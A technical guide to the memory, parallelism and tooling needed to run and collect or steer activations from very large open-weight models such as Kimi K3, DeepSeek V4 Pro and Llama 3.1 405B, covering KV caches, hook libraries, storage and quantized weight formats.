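Moonshot AI's K3 mixes two kinds of layer. Moonshot AI lists 24 layers of latent attention, whose cache grows with the text, and 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention whose memory has a fixed size. A KDA layer keeps a matrix $W$ that maps keys to values and rewrites it at every token. In the notation of *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), slightly simplified, the update is

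$$W_i = W_{i-1} D_i + \beta_i \,(v_i - W_{i-1} D_i k_i)\, k_i^{\top}$$

The diagonal matrix $D_i$ decays $W$ at a separate rate for each component of the key. The bracket is the difference between the token's value $v_i$ and the value that the decayed $W$ returns for its key $k_i$. The layer writes this correction into $W$ with strength $\beta_i$. The layer keeps only traces of old tokens in $W$, so exact recall over long distances depends on the 24 other layers.

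The model card doesn't give the width of K3's latent vector. If it is the same as DeepSeek-V3's, the 24 layers that cache this vector need about 28 KB per token, or 29 GB for K3's full context of 1,048,576 tokens. According to vLLM, the fixed state of one KDA layer takes roughly as much memory as one layer's latent cache for a few thousand tokens. If we assume that figure is 3,000 tokens, the 69 KDA layers need about 240 MB per text.

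For texts shorter than those few thousand tokens, the fixed state uses more memory than an ordinary latent cache would. Processing a thousand short prompts at once would take around 240 GB for the KDA states alone.

### When the cache sets the number of GPUs

The last column of the table divides the size of the weights by the cache of one text.

| Model and cache format | Cache per token | One text of 131,072 tokens | Texts at which the cache equals the weights |
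|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, BF16 | 516 KB | 68 GB | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, BF16 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB | 73 |
| Kimi K3, BF16 (estimate) | 28 KB plus fixed state | about 4 GB | about 400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly FP8 (estimate) | 5 KB | about 0.65 GB | about 1,400 |

Eight H200s can hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in BF16. If the engine may fill 95% of their memory, 262 GB remains for the cache, enough for three texts of 131,072 tokens. Generating 32 such texts at once takes 2,165 GB of cache by the time they are complete. With the weights, that makes 2,975 GB, which takes 24 H200s, three times as many as before. They could be arranged as a pipeline of three nodes with 42 layers each. For V4 Pro, the cache for 32 texts of the same length takes only about 21 GB in total, so the number of GPUs depends only on the weights.

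The researcher could also keep the eight H200s and generate the Llama texts three at a time. This takes longer because each pass over the weights then produces tokens for fewer texts. The cache makes more GPUs necessary only when a single text doesn't fit, as happened to the user whose first K3 setup on 16 H200s had room for only about 22,000 tokens.

The total free memory can also overstate the room for the cache. Tensor parallelism divides the attention heads among the GPUs. Llama's 8 key-value heads divide evenly among 8 GPUs, but with 16 GPUs, each head's cache has to be stored on two of them. DeepSeek-V3 caches a latent vector that serves every head, so each GPU usually keeps a full copy. Eight H200s running DeepSeek-V3 have about 50 GB free per GPU after the weights, enough for five texts of 131,072 tokens. The eight GPUs together still hold only five texts, because each stores the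 same cache.

SGLang's test of K3 on 16 H200s is consistent with this. The cache had room for about 309,000 tokens, or 8.5 GB under the assumption above. If that were spread over all the GPUs, each would hold only half a gigabyte, although each had about 38 GB left after the weights.

The alternative is data parallelism for the attention layers, in which each GPU handles different texts and stores only their caches, but needs a full copy of the attention weights. This suits a large batch of medium-length texts, while splitting the weights across GPUs leaves more room for one very long text.

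### The context limits published for V4 Pro

Published setups for V4 Pro on eight H200s support very different context lengths. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a recipe for the preview version, allows up to 86,016 tokens, while vLLM's setup allows 800,000. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a recipe for the official version from August, supports the full 1,048,576 tokens and has room for about 3.1 million tokens in the cache.

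The 800,000-token limit comes from data parallelism, since vLLM copies the non-expert layers to every GPU. Based on the dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4*, the routed experts take about 822 GB, or 103 GB per GPU. The remaining parameters, about 25 billion at one byte each, add 25 GB to every GPU. vLLM can use about 134 GB of each H200, which leaves 6 GB for the cache and overhead. A cache of 800,000 tokens takes about 4 GB, and one of a million tokens would leave almost nothing for overhead.

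NVIDIA's newer figure is consistent with the GPUs splitting all the weights evenly and each holding a copy of the cache. In that case, the weights take 112 GB per GPU and leave 22 GB, and a cache of 3.1 million tokens uses about 16 GB of that.

The 86,016 limit is harder to explain. NVIDIA attributes it to GPU memory, but a cache of that length takes less than half a gigabyte, and the preview's weights are slightly smaller than the official version's. Either the software of the time used much more working memory, or NVIDIA chose a cautious setting. NVIDIA describes the recipe's H200 setups as secondary and "best-effort", and tuned them on a workload whose inputs average 64K tokens, well under the limit. The limit is specific to that recipe. The official version has the same structure apart from the added draft module, so the preview can probably handle far longer texts on eight H200s with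 newer software.

Using the lower limit in an evaluation could distort the results. According to vLLM, V4 Pro's highest reasoning setting needs a context of at least 393,216 tokens, and a model that runs out of room before it answers will usually score zero. vLLM also says that low scores for K3 come more often from truncated answers than from wrong ones. Researchers should report how many outputs hit the limit.

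The two arrangements also differ in how many long traces they can process at once. NVIDIA's holds 3.1 million tokens, enough for seven traces of 393,216 tokens. vLLM's needs room for 800,000 tokens on each GPU, enough for two such traces per GPU, or sixteen on the node.

### Quantized caches and eviction

Storing the cache in FP8 halves its size compared with BF16. The cache for a full-length Llama text then takes 34 GB, and eight H200s can hold seven such caches instead of three alongside the BF16 weights.

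There is little evidence on how cache quantization affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues write that it has "minimal impact on model performance" but give no figures. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the loss from a four-bit cache as marginal but gives no figures for long texts. DeepSeek also trained that model with the rounding in place, so a model trained without it, such as Llama, may lose more accuracy. Even in V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek kept the cache of the most recent tokens in FP8 because it was more sensitive to rounding.

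One would expect an FP8 cache to cause errors on long texts, because finding one fact among 100,000 tokens depends on its key scoring higher than all the others, and rounding slightly changes every score. A researcher who wants to use an FP8 cache with a model released without one should run a sample of the longest inputs in both formats, since short benchmark questions barely test the cache.

vLLM can't run this comparison for V4 Pro because it accepts only an FP8 cache for the model. NVIDIA calls the format "required, not a tuning choice". *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same format, with BF16 for the 64 numbers that carry position and FP8 for the rest. An FP8 cache is therefore part of the reference run for V4 Pro, whereas a researcher who uses one for Llama has to justify the change. The cache format is easier to get wrong for K3, because vLLM's quick-start command leaves it at the default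 while its benchmark command sets FP8. Two researchers who copy commands from the same article may therefore be running different caches.

A serving engine evicts the caches of finished texts to make room for new ones, and if it needs them again it has to recompute them, which takes time. Eviction can also mean dropping tokens from a text that the model is still working on, for example by keeping only a sliding window of recent ones. The model can no longer attend to the dropped tokens. Zhao and colleagues note that such windows compromise long-context reasoning, but again they give no measurements.

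V4's compression also discards information, but it is part of the released model because DeepSeek trained the model with it. If a researcher adds a window to Llama to save memory, a failure on a long document could come from the window rather than from the released model.

Moving part of the cache to ordinary memory avoids the problem. vLLM supports this for V4 Pro, and the stored numbers stay the same.

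### Reusing the cache of a shared prefix

Many studies send prompts that begin with the same long text, or sample many answers to one prompt. In a standard transformer, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the engine can compute the keys and values for the shared text once and reuse them. For 100 answers to a 100,000-token prompt, Llama's cache for the prompt takes 52 GB with sharing and about 5,200 GB without.

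The newer designs complicate prefix reuse. A KDA layer overwrites its state at every token, so the engine has to save copies at chosen points. vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt and can add others at intervals, for example every 32K tokens. vLLM turns prefix reuse off by default for K3. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that a compressed entry in V4 is valid only for the exact prefix that produced it. The engine can reuse entries up to the last complete block and must recompute the rest. If it hasn't stored the uncompressed recent tokens, restoring them exactly means running 128 tokens for each of the 61 layers, or 7,808 tokens.

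DeepSeek found this too demanding for its own service. For V4.1-Flash, it recomputes only the last 128 tokens and accepts an approximate state. The model's computation for the rest of the prompt then depends slightly on where the reused part ended, and therefore on which prompts the server processed earlier. DeepSeek reports that response quality barely suffers. But in a study that compares activations or small differences in probability, the order of the prompts becomes a hidden variable.

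Prefix reuse also interferes with interpretability work, because the engine skips the layers' computation for the reused tokens and so produces no activations to record for them in that run. Turning prefix reuse off solves both problems and only adds computing time.

### Generating first and collecting activations afterwards

A researcher who wants activations from long reasoning traces can generate the traces with a fast serving engine, save the tokens, and later feed each complete trace to the model as a prompt. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a single pass gives the same values as recording them during generation, apart from rounding.

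This replay processes all the tokens in parallel, so it is usually much faster than generating the text again. It can also need far less cache. Because no tokens are generated after the trace, the software can discard each layer's keys and values as soon as that layer is done. For Llama, the keys and values for a 131,072-token text take 0.54 GB for one layer, compared with 68 GB for all 126. The working activations take more memory than in generation because all the tokens are processed at once. In K3, one vector per token for a text of that length takes 1.9 GB, and its layers can draw on up to nine such sets from different depths. Software can reduce this memory by processing the text in pieces, but then it has to keep the cache.

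Researchers should save the token IDs as well as the text, because converting text back into tokens can split it differently. The saved sequence must also include the hidden reasoning and the control markers. K3 and the official V4 Pro use special code instead of the usual template file to build prompts, so research software that does its own formatting may get the prompt wrong.

To save computation, V4.1-Flash normally runs all but the last 128 prompt tokens through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. If a trace is replayed as an ordinary prompt, most of its tokens will therefore have no activations in the last 20 layers, so the researcher needs software that forces every token through all the layers.

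The replay will rarely match the generation bit for bit. vLLM, for example, uses different programs for K3's KDA layers when processing a prompt and when generating text. In an MoE model, a tiny difference can make the router choose another expert, and in V4 it can also change which entries the indexer picks. DeepSeek has written routines for V4 whose results don't depend on how texts are batched, which removes one source of variation if the research software uses them.

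A simple check is to save the probability of each generated token and compare it with the probability in the replay. Isolated small differences come from ordinary rounding. If the gap widens along the trace, the two runs probably differ in something more basic, such as the cache format or how they handle long contexts.

Replay also works for some experiments that change activations, such as altering one value and measuring the effect on the next token's probabilities. It cannot show what the model would have written after the change. The researcher has to intervene during generation to see that, with the full cache in memory.

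## Reading and changing activations in a running model

Replaying a saved trace and intervening during generation both need software that can reach activations before the model overwrites them. The simplest method is to use hooks, a feature of PyTorch, the Python framework used for nearly all open-weight models. A PyTorch model consists of nested modules, such as a layer and the attention block and feed-forward network inside it. A hook is a function that a researcher can attach to any module, and PyTorch calls it with the module's output each time the module runs. The hook can save this output or replace it with a changed version, which the rest of the model uses.

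Hooks rely on step-by-step execution, in which Python code on the CPU launches each operation on the GPU. Serving engines get much of their speed by avoiding this, so researchers often have to choose between running a model quickly and being able to read or change its activations.

### Why fast engines hide activations

A GPU program, or kernel, reads its inputs from GPU memory and writes its result back. For simple operations, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so engines fuse neighbouring operations into one kernel. A fused kernel might apply the activation function in a feed-forward network and multiply the result by a gate. The value between the two operations exists only briefly inside the processor, so hooks can't read or change it.

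Launching kernels from the CPU also takes time, so engines record the kernels of a whole pass as a CUDA graph and replay it for later passes. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the replay uses fixed tensor shapes and memory addresses and does not involve the CPU. A Python hook is not a kernel, so the graph leaves it out. The hook may run once while the engine records, but replay skips it without raising an error.

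With batching, the engine puts the current tokens of all active requests into one table at each step, with one row per token. Some rows may come from prompts the model is still processing and others from unfinished answers. The table has no labels, so a hook needs the engine's records to match rows to prompts. If the hook adds a steering vector to the whole table, it also steers any control prompts in the batch.

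Attention scores, the weights that a token gives to earlier tokens, are even harder to get. For a prompt of 16,384 tokens, one head produces a matrix of 268 million scores, which takes up 0.54 GB in BF16. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads, so the scores for one layer take up 69 GB. FlashAttention, the usual method in vLLM and SGLang, works through the keys in small blocks on the chip and keeps only running totals. It never writes the full matrix to GPU memory, so researchers can't read the scores from there. Its output is the same as standard attention's apart from rounding.

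In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary hooks made the small model Qwen3-1.7B 114% slower at processing a prompt and 117% slower at generating a token. The hooks disrupted the optimized execution and made the GPU wait while each tensor moved to ordinary memory.

### What a hook captures when the model is split

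Tensor parallelism splits some activations across GPUs and copies others. With eight GPUs, each computes 16 of Llama 3.1 405B's 128 attention heads and an eighth of the neurons in each feed-forward network. A researcher who wants the activations of all the neurons in a layer has to join the pieces from all eight GPUs. Each GPU usually holds a full copy of the residual stream, so saving it from all eight stores the same vector eight times.

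Errors are easiest to make at the output of a block, where the GPUs sum their partial results. A hook that reads the value before this sum gets a vector of the right size but with the wrong numbers. If eight GPUs each add a steering vector before the sum, the steering is eight times too strong.

In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer passes on two separate tensors, the output of its feed-forward network and the residual stream from before that output is added. The next layer adds them in a fused kernel. A hook that saves only the first tensor therefore records the output of one feed-forward network instead of the full residual stream.

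In an MoE model, an expert produces activations only for the tokens the router sends to it. The engine sorts tokens by expert before the computation and restores their order afterwards, so researchers need the router's choices to match the captured rows to tokens. A typical expert in Kimi K3 processes one token in 56, so collecting a million examples from it takes about 56 million tokens of text. The router's scores and the experts' combined output are much easier to use because they exist for every token.

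### Tools that run the model step by step

Hugging Face's Transformers library is the usual way to run a model from plain Python code. It can return the hidden states (the vectors passed from layer to layer) with a single option, and hooks can access the output of any other module. When a model needs several GPUs, the library can place whole layers on each. Hooks then receive complete tensors, but only one GPU works at a time.

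TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, uses its own implementation of each model, with hook points throughout, including at the attention scores. A new architecture needs new code before the library can run it. NNsight instead wraps the existing PyTorch model. Its users write ordinary Python that reads or replaces a value at a chosen module, and the same experiment can run locally or on a remote machine.

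Yu and colleagues compared several of these methods on 500 real chat prompts, using models of up to 14 billion parameters on one H100. With one hidden state saved per layer, NNsight added 21% to 57% overhead over plain Transformers. With seven hooks per layer, PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60% and NNsight added 54% to 71%. The built-in option ran out of memory on batches of 64 prompts because it kept all the hidden states on the GPU until the batch finished.

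NNsight and TransformerLens are much slower than the serving engine vLLM. When Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each generated token took 154% longer with NNsight and 443% longer with TransformerLens than with unmodified vLLM. Across their steering and probing tests, the two tools' throughput was 85% to 99.8% lower than vLLM's. With an 85% reduction, a job that takes one hour in vLLM takes almost seven.

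For a few hundred short prompts this hardly matters, and step-by-step tools are easier to debug. They are also better suited to computing gradients, since serving engines are built only for forward passes. Computing gradients requires keeping every layer's intermediate values in GPU memory until the backward pass has used them, or recomputing them, so the extra memory grows with the number of layers and tokens.

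### Tools that work inside a serving engine

vLLM can now save hidden states itself. The researcher lists the layers, and the engine treats the extraction as a form of speculative decoding, the method in which a small draft network guesses several tokens ahead. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* describes how this path writes the chosen hidden states and the token IDs to files. According to vLLM's *Extract hidden states*, the last layer's output comes without the model's final normalization, which the researcher has to apply before converting it into token scores.

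vLLM keeps the extracted states in the same paged memory as the KV cache, so extraction works together with prefix reuse. This is convenient, but the states can take up a lot of room in models with small caches. One K3 vector takes 14 KB, about half of the estimated 28 KB per token for the model's cache. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single saved layer would need more memory per token than the whole cache.

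IBM's plugin vLLM-Hook can also change activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which captures hidden states, queries and keys, and can add steering vectors. A configuration file specifies the layers, heads and token positions. By default, the plugin now builds its operations into vLLM's CUDA graphs. It does not save attention scores, but can recompute them for selected heads from the saved queries and keys.

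Ko and colleagues describe the overhead as small but give no measurements, and their example configuration is for an 8-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues measured an earlier version of vLLM-Hook and found that the median wait for the first token was 10 to 15 times as long as with plain vLLM, even at one request per second. They attribute this to copies that stalled the GPU and prevented CUDA graph replay. Version 1 changes how capture works, so these figures probably no longer apply.

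To capture a tensor with DMI-Lib, a tool that Yu and colleagues built, the researcher inserts a small module called a HookPoint at the chosen place in the model. When the computation reaches it, a GPU kernel copies the tensor into a reserved buffer, and the model continues immediately. Separate CPU threads then move the data from the buffer to ordinary memory and then to a database. Because the copy is an ordinary kernel, the CUDA graph can include it.

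This gives access to the residual stream, queries, keys, values, feed-forward activations and final scores. In offline batches with seven hooks per layer, the overhead was 0.4% to 6.8% on models of up to 14 billion parameters. These figures are relative to Transformers, not a serving engine. In tests on vLLM at moderate load, the overhead averaged about 6%. With the 14-billion-parameter model split across two or four GPUs using tensor parallelism, the overhead was 1.7% to 3.3%.

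Yu and colleagues also tested the model on prompt processing alone, which produces activations much faster. Overhead rose to between 13% and 32% with a small set of hooks, and a researcher who replays saved traces should plan for these higher figures. With all 325 hooks, including attention scores from a slower attention method, the connection to ordinary memory was too slow for the data, and overhead reached 575% to 726%. DMI-Lib can avoid such delays by dropping data from some requests, but its default of keeping all data and slowing the model down is safer for research.

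DMI-Lib's project page, *DMI*, lists support for only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families and lists activation steering as a future extension.

OrigaMI, from Blum and colleagues, can read and change activations inside vLLM. The user writes a short program that specifies the position, the layers and, if needed, a condition. In one example, the program compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and, if they are similar enough, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. OrigaMI compiles the program into kernels that become part of the CUDA graph. It supports the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, as well as queries, keys, values, attention scores and router scores.

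To get attention scores, it uses a modified FlashAttention kernel called FlashInspect. If $s_c$ is the raw score of key $c$, its final weight is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The kernel can't compute the full sum until it has processed every key. But the sum only grows, so a key's provisional weight can only fall. FlashInspect can therefore discard any key whose provisional weight is below a chosen threshold and check the remaining keys at the end. The weights add up to one, so with a threshold of 0.01, at most 100 keys per query can pass this final check, however long the text is. On texts with 16,000 input tokens, this method raised the time per generated token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores.

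The threshold makes FlashInspect unsuitable for studying thinly spread attention. If a head attends equally to 16,384 tokens, every weight is about 0.00006, and the list for that head will be empty. Studies of attention scores also cover less of the newest models. K3's 69 linear attention layers have no softmax weights for individual earlier tokens, and most of the entries V4 attends to combine several tokens.

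OrigaMI's average overhead over vLLM was 1.84% across nine interpretability methods and four models. The largest model, the dense 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, ran on eight A100s. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added more overhead, with one raising the time per token by 2.6% to 9.1% and five raising it by 13.5% to 42.8%. Five SAEs on a 70-billion-parameter model also took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, which left less room for the KV cache.

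| Tool | How it reaches activations | What it can do | Largest model in these tests | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks in Transformers | Python function after a module | Read and change module outputs | 14 billion | 34–60% over Transformers, seven hooks per layer |
| NNsight, local | Python code around the existing model | Read and change module outputs | 14 billion | 54–71% over Transformers; 154% more time per token than vLLM when steering one layer |
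| TransformerLens | Own implementation with built-in hooks | Read and change most values, including attention scores | 8 billion | 443% more time per token than vLLM when steering one layer |
| vLLM-Hook v1 | Operations in vLLM's CUDA graphs | Read hidden states, queries and keys; steer | No benchmark; example with 8 billion | No figures |
| DMI-Lib | Copying kernel and separate buffer | Read most values except FlashAttention scores | 14 billion | 0.4–6.8% over Transformers; about 6% over vLLM |
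| OrigaMI | Compiled kernels in vLLM's CUDA graphs | Read and change, including router scores; read attention scores | 123 billion | 1.84% over vLLM on average |

The developers of these tools ran most of the comparisons themselves, and their results tend to favour their own work. ProjectDMX reports that its DMI-Lib had 15 to 17 times less overhead than vLLM's built-in extraction in a matched test. On the *vLLM Hook* project page, IBM reports that the plugin's all-token mode gives results numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's extraction and uses less GPU memory.

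The models tested in the table are all much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and K3. Copying activations could well add less relative overhead in these larger models. From Qwen3-14B to Llama 3.1 405B, the total size of one vector per layer grows about tenfold, while the computation per token grows about 27-fold. Compatibility is the harder problem. Blum and colleagues say that each new architecture needs manual hook placement, and K3 and V4 differ more from Llama than the models they tested do.

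The plugin *vLLM-lens* supports models that span several nodes, using tensor and pipeline parallelism. It can apply different probes or steering vectors to prompts in the same batch, but adding other kinds of hook requires changing its source code. The paper *vLLM-Lens* reports that the plugin was about 20% slower than plain vLLM without extraction. Its developers optimized and tested it on the same cluster, so it may perform worse on others.

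The interpretability company Goodfire modified SGLang to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model because, according to its *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, a dataset of 3 billion tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second. In SGLang's prompt-processing test of K3 on 16 GB200s, the best setup handled about 73,000 tokens per second in total. At that speed, the same dataset would take less than 12 hours, not counting the time to save the activations.

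### Numerical side effects of hooks

Even a hook that only reads activations can change the model's output slightly. A fused kernel may keep an intermediate value in 32-bit precision until the next operation. If a hook captures the value, the software has to write it to memory in the model's storage format, usually BF16, and the next operation starts from the rounded number.

Yu and colleagues tested whether DMI-Lib's hooks change a model's output, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model, running in vLLM. In 32-bit precision, hooks at every reachable position left the output bitwise identical. In BF16, hooks on the queries and keys changed the output, but hooks on the token IDs, the values, the attention output, the feed-forward network and the final scores did not. FlashAttention made the attention scores unreachable in both formats.

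A larger model has more places where such a change can matter. K3 and V4 use many specialized fused kernels, and their routers can amplify a tiny difference. OrigaMI's output without steering matched vLLM's token for token, but this is a weaker test than bitwise equality because slightly different probabilities usually lead to the same token.

In a steering experiment, the control run should have the same hooks installed with the steering strength set to zero, so that most of the hooks' side effects cancel in the comparison. Prefix reuse should be off, or at least separate for the two conditions. Steering the prompt changes the keys and values that later layers store, so a control run that reuses them would also be affected by the steering. OrigaMI does not support different interventions on requests that share a cached prefix.

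The researcher can check whether the hooks themselves change the model's output by running a few hundred prompts with and without them, then comparing the difference in token probabilities with ordinary run-to-run variation.

### Doubtful speeds for a 70-billion-parameter model

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system from the Stevens Institute of Technology that needs only modest hardware. It runs Llama 3.1 70B on four RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB each, collects activations from all 80 layers and can also steer the model. The reported speed is about 20 tokens per second, and on the 8-billion-parameter version of the model the system is up to 41 times faster than the baseline.

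The system uses the logit lens, a method that converts the activations of intermediate layers into token predictions to show how the model's prediction develops. Applying the final matrix at every layer for every token would produce about 128,000 scores each time, so the system saves only the 8,192 numbers of the hidden state during generation. It converts them in a batch afterwards and keeps the few highest-scoring tokens.

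But the speeds are not reliable enough for planning. The caption of the table summarizing throughput across models still contains the note "Replace dummy values with measured results." Another table gives 61.3 seconds for generating 1,500 tokens with the 70B model, which is 24.5 tokens per second, but the same row lists 20, and the text gives 75 seconds for the same run. An A6000 can read about 768 GB per second, so four of them need about 46 milliseconds to read 140 GB of weights, which limits generation to about 22 tokens per second. A run of 61.3 seconds would therefore be faster than the hardware allows, and even 20 tokens per second would be unusually close to the limit for a system that also saves activations.

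The steering results have a similar problem. One table reports effects at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. Desai and colleagues may well have a working system, since the weights fit and the method is simple, but anyone considering the same hardware should measure the speed again.

### How much storage activations need

For $T$ tokens, the space needed is

$$S = T \times L \times K \times d \times w$$

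where $L$ is the number of layers saved, $K$ the number of activation types per layer, $d$ the width of each vector and $w$ the bytes per number. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a hidden dimension of 16,384. One residual-stream vector per layer in BF16 therefore takes 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 4.1 MB per token. A million tokens take 4.1 TB, five times as much as the model's weights. Saving the attention and feed-forward outputs as well would triple this.

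Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters. The same space would hold one activation vector per layer of Llama 3.1 405B for about 27 billion tokens.

Most studies can save far fewer activations. A probe usually needs only a few layers, and one layer of the 405B model takes 33 GB per million tokens. For questions about whole prompts, the activation at the last token is often enough. Saving all 126 layers at the last token of 10,000 prompts takes 41 GB. vLLM-Hook can save activations at only the last token or store averages over the tokens. For training an SAE, a random sample of tokens from many texts is usually more useful than every token from fewer texts.

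Researchers can also analyse activations before they leave the machine. A trained probe produces one number per token. An SAE might produce 100 active features per token, which take about 600 bytes with their indices, compared with 32,768 bytes for the full vector. However, nobody can later apply a different probe to the same data, and an SAE loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. Storing the vectors in FP8 halves the space but adds rounding that the model itself did not have.

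Disk write speed can be a tighter limit than disk capacity. At 73,000 tokens per second, saving activations from all 93 layers of K3 would require writing 97 GB per second, far more than an ordinary solid-state disk can handle. Saving one layer's activations would require about 1 GB per second, which a single disk can handle.

While the researcher still has the GPUs, recomputing activations can be faster than storing and reloading them. At the same speed, K3 processes a million tokens in 14 seconds, while reading the 1.3 TB of activations from a disk at 10 GB per second takes more than two minutes. The token IDs need only about 4 MB, so the researcher can keep them and recompute the activations for each new question. Storing activations makes more sense when the analysis will continue after the GPU rental ends.

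### Models without a single residual stream

These calculations assume that one vector per token and layer describes the model's state at that depth. This holds in an ordinary transformer, apart from the cached information about other tokens, because every later block reads the whole running sum, called the residual stream. Patching one vector can therefore transfer a fact from one sentence to another, and a steering vector added early stays in the stream.

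K3 and V4 both change this, in different ways. K3 uses what Moonshot AI calls attention residuals. The model groups its layers into blocks and keeps a separate vector for each block's contribution. The input to a layer is a weighted mixture,

$$x_\ell = \sum_b \alpha_{\ell,b}\, s_b$$

where $s_b$ is the stored vector of block $b$ and the weights $\alpha_{\ell,b}$ are positive and add up to one. They differ from layer to layer and also depend on the token. A late layer can therefore draw heavily on an early block and nearly ignore the ones in between.

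A researcher now has to specify which vector counts as the activation. The layer reads the mixture $x_\ell$, so that is a natural place for a probe. A steering vector added there affects that layer directly but does not persist in the stored vectors. Adding it to $s_b$ makes it available to all later layers, which use it with different weights. To transfer the full state at one token, as in activation patching, the researcher has to replace all the stored vectors, up to nine in total. Saving nine vectors takes about 130 KB per token, a tenth of the space needed for one vector from each of the 93 layers, but loses the detail within each block.

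DeepSeek V4 uses hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams, four in DeepSeek's design. If $X$ is the table with one stream per row, a layer computes

$$X' = BX + C\,F(AX)$$

Here $A$ combines the streams into one input for the block $F$, $C$ distributes the block's output among the streams, and $B$ mixes the streams with each other. One vector per layer no longer gives the full state, and saving all the streams takes four times the space. Software written for a single vector may stop with an error or, worse, silently save only part of the state.

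DeepSeek constrains the mixing matrix $B$ so that its entries are non-negative and each row and column adds up to one, at least approximately. Mixing therefore leaves the average of the four streams unchanged, so the average grows much as an ordinary residual stream does, by a scaled copy of each block's output. Mixing also preserves a steering vector added equally to all four streams, while a vector added to only one stream gradually spreads to the others. It is therefore reasonable to start by probing the average and adding steering vectors equally to all four streams. But each block reads its own combination of the streams, so a probe on the average can miss information that the model uses.

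The logit lens also needs more care. In an ordinary model, the final normalization and output matrix can be applied directly to an intermediate residual stream. K3 and V4 first have to combine several vectors, and the final combination was learned for the end of the network. A poor prediction from a middle layer may therefore reflect the wrong combination more than what the model has computed so far. Papers on these models should name the exact tensor they read or changed, since "the residual stream at layer 40" no longer identifies a single tensor.

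## Which released version of the weights counts as the model

A paper on one of these models also has to name the exact weights it used, because the model's name no longer identifies them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the BF16 weights are clearly the original, since Meta trained the model in BF16, published those weights, and made the FP8 version by rounding them. For many newer models, the developer publishes a low-bit file as the main release, and a BF16 file of the same model may just be a copy of it.

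ralphmao's *A Dive into LLM Quantization* reports that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 from the start. Moonshot AI also released Kimi K2 in FP8, but ralphmao's table lists it as quantized after training, so a higher-precision original must have existed. Moonshot AI then moved to INT4 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6* recipe also lists INT4 for the later Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Format of the main release | When the low-bit rounding began |
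|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | BF16 | No low-bit rounding |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly FP8 | During pretraining |
| Kimi K2 | Mostly FP8 | After training |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | INT4 experts, the rest in BF16 | During post-training |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4 experts, most of the rest in BF16 | From supervised fine-tuning onward |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MXFP4 experts, most of the rest in FP8 | During post-training |

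The last column matters more for research than the format does, because it shows whether the low-bit weights are the model itself or an approximation of it.

### How block scaling works

A four-bit floating-point number (FP4) can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Most weights in a language model are much smaller than 0.5, so direct rounding would turn nearly all of them into zero. Block-scaled formats solve this by storing one scale factor for each small group of weights. The software divides the weights by this factor before rounding and multiplies by it again when it uses them. *Four Over Six* (2025) gives the group size as 32 for MXFP4 and 16 for NVFP4, NVIDIA's own four-bit format. In MXFP4 the factor must be a power of two. NVFP4 allows any FP8 number, according to AMD, and adds a 32-bit factor for the whole matrix.

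A common rule for MXFP4 is to divide the weights in a block by the power of two that brings the largest to between 4 and 8. If the largest weight is 0.40, that power of two is 1/16.

| Original weight | Divided by 1/16 | Stored FP4 value | Weight in MXFP4 | Weight with a factor of 1/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.40 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| −0.17 | −2.72 | −3 | −0.1875 | −0.200 |
| 0.06 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.067 |
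| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weight, 0.40, is beyond the end of the scale, so MXFP4 cuts it to 0.375. It also rounds the smallest weight to zero. The last column uses a scaling factor that NVFP4 can approximate but MXFP4 can't. That factor reproduces 0.40 exactly but moves −0.17 further from its true value than MXFP4 did. NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer factors usually reduce the total error, but the two formats still give different weights.

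FP8 can represent more values and use larger blocks. DeepSeek-V3 has one factor for each 128 × 128 block of weights, according to ralphmao.

### Training with the rounding in place

In post-training quantization, the developer finishes training the model and then rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Quantization-aware training (QAT) does the rounding during training, so the model learns to work with the rounded weights it will run with.

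*DeepSeek-V4* describes the procedure for the experts. The optimizer, the part of the training software that adjusts the weights, keeps a master copy $w$ in 32-bit precision. At each step the software rounds this copy to MXFP4, runs the model with the rounded weights $\hat{w}$ and measures the loss $L$. Slightly simplified, the update is

$$\hat{w} = Q(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}}$$

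where $Q$ is the rounding and $\eta$ the step size. Rounding is a staircase function, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere and would stop all learning. The update therefore ignores the rounding and applies the gradient for $\hat{w}$ directly to $w$. Researchers call this the straight-through estimator.

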